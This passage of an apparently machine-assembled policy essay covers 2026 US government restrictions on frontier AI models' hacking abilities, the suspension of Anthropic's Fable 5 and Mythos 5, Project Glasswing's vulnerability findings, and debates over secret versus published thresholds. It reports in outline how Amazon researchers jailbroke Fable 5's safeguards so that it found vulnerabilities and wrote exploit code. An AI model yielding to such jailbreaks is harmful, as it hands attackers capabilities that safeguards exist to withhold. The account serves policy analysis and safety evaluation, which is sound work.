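An automatic rule is quick and predictable, and it applies equally to companies the government likes and dislikes. Charlie Bullock's concern about a hostile president, quoted by thezvi, covered emergency shutdowns as well as rulemaking. A rule also protects against officials who do too little, perhaps because they fear the economic cost or lack the staff to understand the evidence. The post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises how little that bill does to set up the office that would run the system.

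But an automatic rule takes effect even when the test is wrong. A setup mistake like the one in AISI's Zero Energy range could cut off all of a model's customers before anyone noticed. Developers would also have a strong reason to train for the test. And a rule based on a practice network with no grid equipment might not be triggered by the power grid finding, whereas an official could still act on it.

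Hazard levels settle part of the decision in advance. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a proposal from November 2026, models its levels on nuclear facilities and biosafety laboratories. Biosafety laboratories have four levels, each with its own required precautions, so staff who work with a dangerous virus know what building and equipment they need. Experts use judgment to assign the level, which then determines the precautions without further negotiation.

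The analogy is weaker after release. A virus sample stays in the laboratory if the precautions work, but a released model may have millions of users, and a better scaffold can quickly raise its abilities. So a regulator would have to reassign levels much more often than biologists do.

ARI would also settle much of the response in advance. Its blueprint requires each developer's safety framework to state when development or deployment must stop, and would halt further work during any dispute over whether a safeguard was adequate. This removes the developer's incentive to prolong the dispute, but it could let a regulator stop a project just by raising doubts. A reasonable compromise is to make a narrow, temporary restriction automatic and require an official to cancel, extend or widen it within a few days, with published reasons. An error would then do less harm, and the model would not stay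 fully available just because officials failed to act.

### Whether companies should help write the thresholds

Companies know best how their models work and which tests are practical. A threshold that officials wrote without them might be impossible to measure, or easy to meet without making a model safer. Companies have also proposed strict rules for themselves. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Anthropic called in June 2026 for a testing regime like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of models that failed.

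Anthropic's later draft is a reason for caution because it shows how a company's recent experience can influence a rule for everyone. The draft, which would require the government to persuade a judge before stopping a model, came four months after the government had suspended two of Anthropic's models. Hashim sees it as a company's attempt to protect itself from a capricious executive, a concern that may be understandable. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the wording on state laws (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

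The severity figures are another example of the problem, since a company that helps write a threshold knows better than anyone whether its current products would cross it. Cimino said that Anthropic took the figures directly from California's law, and conceded that it was probably time to re-evaluate them. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) says that none of the recent incidents at AI companies came close to them.

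Influence over the evaluators can matter as much as influence over the wording. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and Bullock expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The FRONTIER Act would license evaluators and require them to prove they are independent of the industry. OpenAI's blueprint raises a similar difficulty because CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it evaluates. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a body that can update its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party.

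Under ARI's approach, developers would supply evidence and comments, but the regulator would set the standard, which could become stricter but never less protective of the public. Public consultation, which the FRONTIER Act requires for its regulations, would let critics see what companies had asked for. The regulator would still need its own technical staff, because officials who cannot check a company's claim that a threshold is unworkable will probably have to accept it.

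## How the United States applied an unpublished threshold in 2026

In June 2026 the US government began restricting AI models because of their hacking ability, without publishing the level of ability that would trigger a restriction. On June 2, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review. By the end of the month, an export order had led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI had limited the release of its next models at the government's request.

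### What the executive order set up

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and required them to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Defense Department, decides which models qualify after consulting officials such as the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser.

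A participating developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and officials choose together. Public release can come later still. If the government had the full 30 days and the partners then had the model to themselves for two weeks, the public could get it 44 days after the government did.

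The order also specifies that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that the president could not lawfully have created such a system without a statute authorising it. But the clause only limits what officials can do under that section. Another part of the order preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws, including export controls.

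The order's capability red line specifies an ability and who assesses it, but the order keeps the test secret and doesn't define the harm. The red line covers only hacking, so a model dangerous solely because of its knowledge of biology would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned of further gaps if major developers declined to take part or the review was too short to find the risks.

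Officials also told CAISI, a civilian testing unit, to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against hacking requests, including classifiers (smaller AI systems that detect and block suspicious requests and answers). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work. The government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to a person close to Anthropic cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

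Amazon researchers then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives a more alarming account, in which Amazon and five other companies unlocked the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model.

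Officials called Anthropic on Friday, June 12. A source close to the company told Fox Business that the officials asked it to take down Fable 5 within 90 minutes and gave no details of the problem. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

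Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs an export licence. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia.

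Both grounds were open to challenge. In three published opinions since 2009, the department had taken the view that remote use of cloud software is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Fable 5 users receive answers, never the weights or source code. It also notes that the rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, whereas the letter covered foreign nationals from all countries. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. Unlike the letter, China's draft export rules exempt remote use of restricted models.

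### Whether Fable 5 had crossed a line

Anthropic's main objection was that the jailbreak gave nobody new capabilities. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it argued that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities without a jailbreak. It later reported that GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including its own smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5.

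If these results are right, the information in the Amazon report was no reason to withdraw Fable 5, because an attacker could have got it elsewhere. But the results don't show that Fable 5 was safe. Someone who found one gap in the safeguards might have found a wider one, and the underlying model was much better at hacking than Haiku 4.5. Anthropic replied that testers had spent thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a broad range of hacking abilities. It conceded that someone probably would eventually.

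The government appears to have treated a successful bypass of a model's safeguards as enough to justify a restriction, while Anthropic thought the bypass should also have to expose an ability that other public models lacked. Anthropic argued that the government's standard would halt almost all new releases, because every developer's safeguards have some narrow weakness. Nobody outside the government could tell which standard applied.

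On June 14, a group of cybersecurity professionals asked Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross in an open letter to lift the restrictions. SC Media identifies the group's leader as Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. About 80 people had signed the letter within days, and the total later passed 100. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that the signatories thought Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". They argued that Chinese open-weight models were only months behind, so the order took the best tools from defenders without hindering adversaries much. They also asked for an open, scientific process for judging AI risks.

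Four days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress sent Lutnick 12 questions. In their letter, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether the department had tested every model against the same standard and what Anthropic would have to do to regain access. A published threshold would have made much of this clear in advance.

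### Different accounts of the government's motive

Officials and their sources gave several reasons for the order. Albergotti (2026) reported two of them in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, an article for the news site Semafor. S&P Global (2026) covered later testimony by Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau.

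| Reason | Who gave it | Reply or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere might use the models | Lutnick, in the letter to Anthropic | The order covered citizens of every foreign country, including allies |
| Anthropic refused to fix a serious jailbreak | David Sacks, an adviser to Trump | A source close to Anthropic said it never refused and had received no details |
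| A group linked to China might already have used Mythos | A person familiar with the matter | Anthropic said the White House did not raise this in their talks |
| The government had evaluated the risks of the model spreading | Kessler, testifying to Congress in July | Kessler placed the assessment work in another part of the department |

These reasons are compatible. The jailbreak explains the action against Fable 5, which anyone could use. It explains the action against Mythos 5 poorly, because the partners who used that version already had most of its hacking abilities without a jailbreak. Suspected access from China would better explain the restriction on Mythos 5, but the evidence of that access comes from one unnamed source.

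Some people suspected retaliation, because Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons and was suing the Defense Department for declaring it a threat to the supply chain. Sacks denied any connection. Bracy quoted an unnamed official who called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

The steps Anthropic could reasonably have taken to end the suspension depend on the motive behind it. Better classifiers would address a jailbreak, but they would not stop a foreign intelligence service from using a stolen account. Several sources told Fox Business that the government had presented the release as the first test case for the new executive order. Anthropic then failed that test without having seen the standard, even though officials had reportedly approved the model.

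### The terms on which access returned

Mythos 5 came back first, after Lutnick allowed Anthropic on June 26 to provide it without a licence to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

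Four days later Lutnick withdrew the export controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1, 19 days after suspending it, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved users. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but the classifier also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, lists three other terms from Lutnick's letter: Anthropic would look for security risks itself, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

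Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to its models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power. None of these terms specifies how much hacking ability a future model may have. A competitor reading them would learn that cooperation helps, but not which models need a review or how good their safeguards must be.

Anthropic began drafting a common scale for rating jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak would score higher if it gave users abilities well beyond those of other available tools, worked for many kinds of attack, took little effort to use and was easy to find. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first two criteria. The scale could make disputes like June's easier to settle, but the government would still have to decide what score justifies withdrawing a model from public use.

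### The limited release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was still unavailable, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to restrict who could use GPT-5.6 at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Officials wanted time to test new models while they were still designing the testing framework.

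OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved companies. In a memo to staff quoted by Quartz (2026), chief executive Sam Altman said officials were approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI said publicly that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. The limited release lasted about two weeks.

The restriction covered all three versions of GPT-5.6, not only Sol, the strongest. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* describes the middle version, Terra, as performing similarly to GPT-5.5, which the public could already use. A capability threshold would probably have let OpenAI release Terra at once, unless Terra was unusually good at hacking for a model of its general ability. Officials may have had evidence of this, but they published none.

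No order compelled OpenAI to consent, but Anthropic had lost its two newest models two weeks earlier after disagreeing with the same administration. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's process. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the supposedly voluntary programme had become an involuntary system of approval before release.

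The case also exposed gaps in the 30-day limit. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, points out that nobody had defined when the period starts, what justifies an extension or what happens when it runs out. De Mooy proposes letting the developer release the model at the deadline unless the government invokes a specific legal power and gives its reasons.

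### The framework finished in August

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the start of August, and the White House decided not to publish it. Developers do not have to disclose the results of a review or even whether they took part. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that OpenAI disclosed it had submitted its Astra model, and Altman called the process "productive".

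The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes it as covering certain models whose developers do not release their code to the public. If so, a developer could avoid review by releasing a model's weights openly, even though early testing matters most for these releases because they cannot be reversed.

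Allen's organisation, the nonprofit Protect Democracy, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued four agencies on September 1. It also wants to know which companies are trusted partners and what legal authority supports the scheme. A White House spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* defended the secrecy, saying the government need not publicise material simply because it is unclassified.

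On October 30, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that one is a seven-page document dated July 31, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government cited exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws, and privileged communications within the government. The last exemption mainly protects advice officials give before a decision, so it fits a draft better than a finished framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September.

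### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term the administration now uses for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes four layers of control that the companies promised to adopt:

- monitoring models in training and use for dangers such as hacking, biological threats and chemical threats
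- an internal team that checks this monitoring and fixes problems
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the company's board

The accord covers more dangers than the executive order, but it is voluntary and contains no capability threshold. An auditor could confirm that a company monitors its models for hacking ability but could not judge whether the models have too much of it.

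Trump announced an interagency Super Intelligence Force on October 4 and gave it 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research institute, reports that Emil Michael, one of the force's leaders, has said the government would probably use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". The controls would then depend on the company's behaviour, so a cooperative company could release a more dangerous model than an uncooperative one could.

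### The case for a secret threshold

Governments have good reasons to keep some parts of a test secret. If the NSA published its practice networks, developers could train a model to fail on them and then release it with its hacking abilities largely intact. Foreign governments could also learn from the tasks. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticizes the order overall but acknowledges that a classified benchmark keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. A realistic test might also include flaws in widely used software that its makers have not yet fixed.

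A secret threshold is also easier to change. AISI's hardest hacking test lasted one model generation, and the NSA could replace a test like that without waiting for a public consultation. This is an advantage only if officials change the threshold in response to new evidence, and outsiders cannot check whether they do.

The order lets officials share assessments with developers, so the threshold is less secret than it seems. A company that submits four models and learns that two are covered can roughly infer where the threshold is. A new company has no earlier assessments to learn from, so secrecy gives established developers an advantage.

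### The case for publication

A developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model before learning whether the government will restrict it. A public threshold would let the developer plan for the delay, strengthen its safeguards or train a less capable version. Its customers need some certainty too. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained in June that hospitals in Britain had lost a model they were testing because of a foreign government's decision.

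Publishing a threshold also lets outsiders see unequal treatment. During the suspension, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 stayed available even though, by Anthropic's account, both could do what the Amazon report described. The government may have had a sound reason for the difference, such as the greater abilities behind Fable 5's safeguards. But without a published threshold, neither Anthropic nor Congress could tell whether officials had applied any standard.

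The Cato Institute's greatest concern is that a president could call a model dangerous for political reasons, such as because its answers seemed "too woke" or its developer had criticised the administration. Cato goes too far in suggesting that companies cannot challenge such a decision in court, since an Anthropic customer did sue over the June order. But a judge can review a decision much more easily against a written standard. Published criteria would also have helped the administration, which could have answered the accusation of retaliation by showing that Fable 5 failed a test that other models passed.

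Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* adds that government testing is supposed to reassure people who cannot test a model themselves. They learn little from an approval if they don't know what the standard was or who applied it.

### A public screen followed by classified tests

Most of the reasons for secrecy concern the test tasks, whereas the reasons for publication mostly concern the definition, the procedure and the outcome. A government can therefore keep the first secret and publish the rest. De Mooy cites export rules that set public limits on the length of encryption keys and the performance of computer hardware while the government's own methods of assessment stayed classified. Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could publish a threshold for AI models in an existing holding category for newly controlled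 technologies. An illustrative rule could read:

The NSA must review any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and any smaller model that passes a published set of hacking exercises. The government may restrict a model only if secret tests show that it can take over a protected network without human help. Officials must publish the outcome within 30 days. If they miss this deadline, the developer may release the model.

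The comparison with hardware has limits. A manufacturer can calculate a chip's speed from its design, and the figure stays the same after the sale, whereas a model's measured hacking ability varies with the test and can rise after release.

Officials could still apply the secret tests unfairly, so someone outside the NSA would need clearance to compare results across companies. The Atlantic Council proposes giving CAISI the main testing role and letting the export control bureau restrict a model only after a written CAISI finding. That finding would go to congressional committees within 48 hours, and an emergency order would lapse after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it.

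Under the illustrative rule, the government could not have restricted Fable 5 in June merely because Amazon had found a jailbreak. It would have had to show that someone using the jailbreak could take over a protected network, and the demonstration Anthropic described fell well short of that. Suspected Chinese access to Mythos 5 would have needed separate treatment because the danger came from who was using the model. Officials could have ordered Anthropic to close the suspected accounts and tighten its checks on partners without taking Fable 5 away from the public.

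## How much defenders gain from the same abilities

The main objection to restricting models that are good at hacking is that defenders need them. A model that finds a flaw in a program can help the owner repair it before anyone exploits it. Owners can also start searching before attackers do, because they have the source code. A restriction affects law-abiding defenders more than criminals, who can use stolen accounts or models from other countries. The security professionals who protested against the suspension of Fable 5 made much the same argument.

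Anthropic began a large practical test of this argument in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview, an early version of Mythos, to selected organisations so they could search their own software. About 50 partners took part in the programme, Project Glasswing.

### What defenders found with Mythos

Mozilla has published some of the clearest results. Its *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) reports that version 150 of the Firefox browser included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities the model had found. An earlier search with Claude Opus 4.6, a publicly available model, led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148.

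Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) rates 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, meaning that ordinary actions such as visiting a web page could trigger them. It rates 80 as moderate, because the victim would have to take unusual steps, and 11 as low. Most high-severity flaws are not enough on their own to take over a computer, because Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a process with little access to the rest of the machine. An attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get out.

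Mozilla fixes any flaw that causes certain kinds of crash, on the assumption that an attacker could exploit it with enough effort. It doesn't normally write an exploit to find out whether the flaw is dangerous. A red line that blocked complete exploits but allowed small test cases that crash the browser would therefore have hindered Mozilla fairly little.

Cloudflare would have lost more under such a line. The company, which carries traffic for millions of websites and applications, ran Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its code repositories. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that other frontier models found many of the same bugs but stopped before showing that an attacker could use them. Mythos Preview combined minor bugs into a serious attack, ran it and corrected its own mistakes, so Cloudflare's staff could spend less time working out which reports were real.

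The table shows how many of the flaws people had confirmed and fixed. Its figures for Cloudflare, the partners as a whole and open-source software in May come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic searched the open-source projects itself because volunteers maintain many of them and much of the internet depends on their code.

| Software | Found | Confirmed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
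| Firefox 150 | 271 | 271 | 271 |
| Cloudflare | About 2,000, of which 400 serious | Fewer false alarms than human testers, in Cloudflare's view | Wherever Cloudflare thought it necessary |
| All partners, by May 2026 | Over 10,000 serious | No total published | No total published |
| Open source, serious flaws only, by May 2026 | 6,202, by the model's estimate | 1,094 of the 1,752 that people had checked | 75 of the 530 reported |
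| Open source, all severities, by November 2026 | 37,966 possible flaws | 6,009 of the 6,376 that outside firms had checked | 629 of the 5,087 reported |

These numbers support the claim that the model finds real flaws. Of the 1,752 open-source reports that people had checked by May, 1,587 described a genuine vulnerability, although the model had overstated the severity of almost 500 of them. The last row comes from a running count by Anthropic (2026) that also includes other Claude models. Its confirmed total is somewhat high because it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

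The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that Anthropic had withheld the details and that almost none of the flaws had patches. He also denied that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. Cloudflare's experience partly supports him, since other models found many of the same bugs, but it also suggests that Mythos Preview was better at turning them into attacks. CAISI's exploit tests, in which Mythos Preview scored well above GPT-5.5, also suggest that it was better at this.

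Part of the improvement came from the harnesses that Mozilla and Cloudflare each built around the model. A harness is software that divides a search into small tasks, runs many copies of the model at once and filters the results. Mozilla had earlier tried searching with older models and no harness, and got too many false alarms for the method to be practical. Cloudflare estimates that a single coding agent usefully covers about 0.1% of a 100,000-line repository before it runs out of working memory. An organisation without the staff to build a harness would probably gain much less from the same model.

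### From a reported flaw to an installed patch

By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. This probably understates their progress, because many reports were recent, maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside check, so some may describe flaws that don't exist. But the low figure also reflects a shortage of people. In May, Anthropic wrote that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to report flaws more slowly.

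Mozilla did much better because it could put many people on the problem. It fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025 and 423 in April 2026, with more than 100 people contributing code. Companies that repair their own code can also move quickly. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities.

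A flood of bug reports can make matters worse for volunteer maintainers. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes how a backlog of reports forced the closure of programmes that reward people for finding bugs, including the one run by cURL, a widely used data transfer tool. A maintainer who can fix ten flaws a month gains little from a list of 500, beyond a better idea of which ten to fix first.

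AI can also write patches, but somebody has to check them. When Cloudflare let a model repair some of its bugs, a few of the patches fixed the original bug but broke other code. Some security teams now aim to install a patch within two hours of a flaw's disclosure. Cloudflare points out that a team whose tests take a day can meet that target only by skipping them.

A patch does nothing until the people who run the software install it. Verizon's annual study of data breaches covers about 13,000 organisations. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that these organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists as known to be exploited, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fix one completely rose from 32 days to 43. These figures predate the surge in flaws found by AI, so slow patching is an older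 problem that the new models add to.

If a patch took two weeks to arrive and a typical organisation took 43 days to install it, the organisation would be exposed for about eight weeks after somebody first found the flaw. For much of that time, attackers could study the published patch. According to Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), attackers are using AI to cut the time they need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours.

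CISA responded in June 2026 with an order to federal agencies. Nextgov's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026) explains that the repair deadline now depends on whether the system is exposed to the public, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and whether it would give them control of the system. Agencies have three days to fix the most dangerous flaws. CyberScoop notes that the order binds only federal agencies, so a private hospital or a town's water company does not have to follow it.

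Some equipment never gets a patch. The manufacturer may have closed or ended support, or a factory may be unable to stop the machine that the software controls. Attackers also look for devices that defenders seldom watch. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarizes investigations by Google's Mandiant unit, describes spies who install malware on routers and similar equipment that cannot run ordinary security software. One kind of malware stayed on victims' networks for nearly 400 days and routinely survived repairs and restarts. A model that finds flaws in such equipment helps an attacker immediately, while the owner may have to replace the device to remove the flaw.

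### Evidence of attackers using AI

In May 2026, Google reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit, which bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular tool for managing computer systems. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the group planned to attack many targets at once but made mistakes that probably hindered the plan. Google told the tool's maker, which issued a patch. In the same research, Google found state-backed groups from China, North Korea and Russia using AI to look for vulnerabilities, according to The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit*.

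There is less evidence that AI has caused a large rise in successful break-ins. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not regard 2025 as the year when breaches were the direct result of AI, and that the vast majority still came from human and organisational failures. Voice phishing, in which a caller tricks an employee into giving access, started 11% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated. Finding every flaw in a company's software would not have prevented these intrusions. But Mandiant's investigations and Verizon's data are from 2025, before models as capable as Mythos existed.

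The best argument for letting defenders search first also comes from Mandiant's figures. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the average time from the release of a patch to the first exploitation of the flaw. This fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024 and about minus seven in 2025, which means that exploitation now begins, on average, about a week before the patch is released. Defenders can prevent these early attacks by finding the flaw sooner, but not by installing patches faster.

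Restrictions on commercial models take a tool away from less skilled attackers as well as from defenders, so the claim that they mainly hurt defenders is only partly right. Skilled criminals and foreign intelligence services may well have alternatives, including open-weight models. But many attackers use ordinary commercial accounts, which a developer can close. The blogger jcmunera summarises a joint analysis by Verizon and Anthropic of 793 malicious users whom Anthropic took action against between March 2025 and February 2026. The median user asked for help with about 15 attack techniques, and Anthropic and Verizon rated fewer than 1% of the users as high or critical risks. The sample leaves out anyone Anthropic didn't catch, and those people are probably more skilled.

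### Whether defence wins in the long run

Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, argues in Mozilla's post on Firefox 150 that defenders can now win "decisively". He says attackers have usually had the advantage because automated tools missed many flaws that an expert could find by reading the code. Defenders could not have experts read all their code, but an attacker could spend months looking for a single flaw. If a model can find whatever an expert can, finding each flaw takes little effort and the attackers' advantage shrinks. In his view, defenders can eventually fix every flaw in a program because the number is finite.

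Mozilla found no kind of flaw that people could find but Mythos Preview couldn't. It also found none that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, which Holley takes as a sign that better models won't keep revealing new kinds indefinitely.

Cloudflare makes the opposite point, that an attacker needs only one opening while defenders have to close them all. How much this matters depends on the share of flaws that defenders have fixed. If they have fixed a share f, and an attacker finds k flaws at random, the chance that at least one still works is:

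> 1 − f^k

The table applies this to an attacker who finds ten flaws in each layer of a program's defences. In the last column, the attacker needs a working flaw in each of two layers, such as the part of a browser that displays pages and the sandbox around it.

| Share of flaws fixed | Attacker gets through one layer | Attacker gets through two layers |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 65% | 42% |
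| 99% | 10% | 1% |

Fixing half the flaws achieves almost nothing against this attacker, so defenders get most of the benefit only once they have fixed nearly all of them. Real attackers don't find flaws at random, though. If they use models similar to the defenders', they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps a defender who searched first. The last column also shows why Cloudflare would put more effort into separating the parts of a system than into patching faster. This approach worked for Mozilla, which had redesigned one part of Firefox after several people escaped the sandbox through it. The model's many attempts to use the same route failed.

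Holley's argument is strongest for old code that changes slowly. Developers who use AI to write software faster also add new flaws, and Holley acknowledges that AI-written programs may become too complicated for people to understand. If a company adds 50 flaws a month and removes 40, its software will have more flaws each month, even if the company is good at finding them.

Many who are optimistic about the long run still expect a dangerous transition. Anthropic predicts that developers will eventually catch flaws before releasing a program, but warns of new risks while people find flaws quickly and patch them slowly. On August 27, 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The letter, quoted in Insurance Journal's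 *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026), calls this period "the defenders' window". Many of the signatories sell AI models or security products, so they have a commercial interest in the warning. But NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports that an oversight body of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, had given the same timescale in June.

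### Why biology is different

Models that could help someone make a biological weapon can also help scientists design vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. The defensive argument is weaker in biology, because designing a defence is only a small part of the work.

Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the publication of the virus's genome in January 2020. The United States authorised the vaccine in December, after the company had tested it on tens of thousands of people. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any Covid-19 vaccine. A model that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only a few days of the eleven months before authorisation. AI could save more time by picking candidates less likely to fail in trials or by improving manufacturing, but doctors would still have to wait to see whether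 the vaccine protected people, and factories would still have to make every dose, whereas a software company can copy a patch a billion times for almost nothing.

Diagnostic tests are closer to software patches. Scientists can design one from a genome in days, and they don't need a long trial to learn whether it detects the virus. Faster tests would let health officials isolate patients earlier, which would gain time for slower defences.

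Holley's argument about finite flaws doesn't apply to biology either. Mozilla can remove a flaw from Firefox permanently, but nobody can repair the human immune system in advance against every possible pathogen. A vaccine against one virus may do nothing against another, and the attacker chooses which virus to use. Defences that work against many pathogens, such as protective masks and better ventilation, avoid this problem, but AI contributes less to them.

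But attackers also face slow physical work, and the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial mostly failed at it even with a model's help. A model that removed this obstacle would change the balance between attackers and defenders much more than one that sped up vaccine design.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Cryptography keeps data private and lets computers prove their identity to one another. The companies said in a joint statement that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics. They didn't name the algorithms or publish their methods, and they said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public.

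A weakness in the mathematics of an algorithm is a harder case for the defensive argument than a flaw in Firefox. Mozilla can patch a flaw and send the fix to users, but an algorithm has no single owner, and the weakness may have no patch. Everyone who uses the algorithm has to replace it, and anyone who learns the method of attack can use it against those who haven't yet done so. If the weakness affects encryption, replacement also comes too late to protect messages that an intruder has already recorded and can decrypt later.

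Defenders can switch to post-quantum cryptography, which mathematicians designed to withstand future quantum computers. The US standards agency, NIST, has published standards for it, and the companies report that the weaknesses don't affect these standards. They had planned to finish switching their own systems several years from now, but have brought the date forward to the first half of 2027. Even these two well-informed companies therefore expect the work to take up to about seven months, and banks and governments with older systems will probably need longer.

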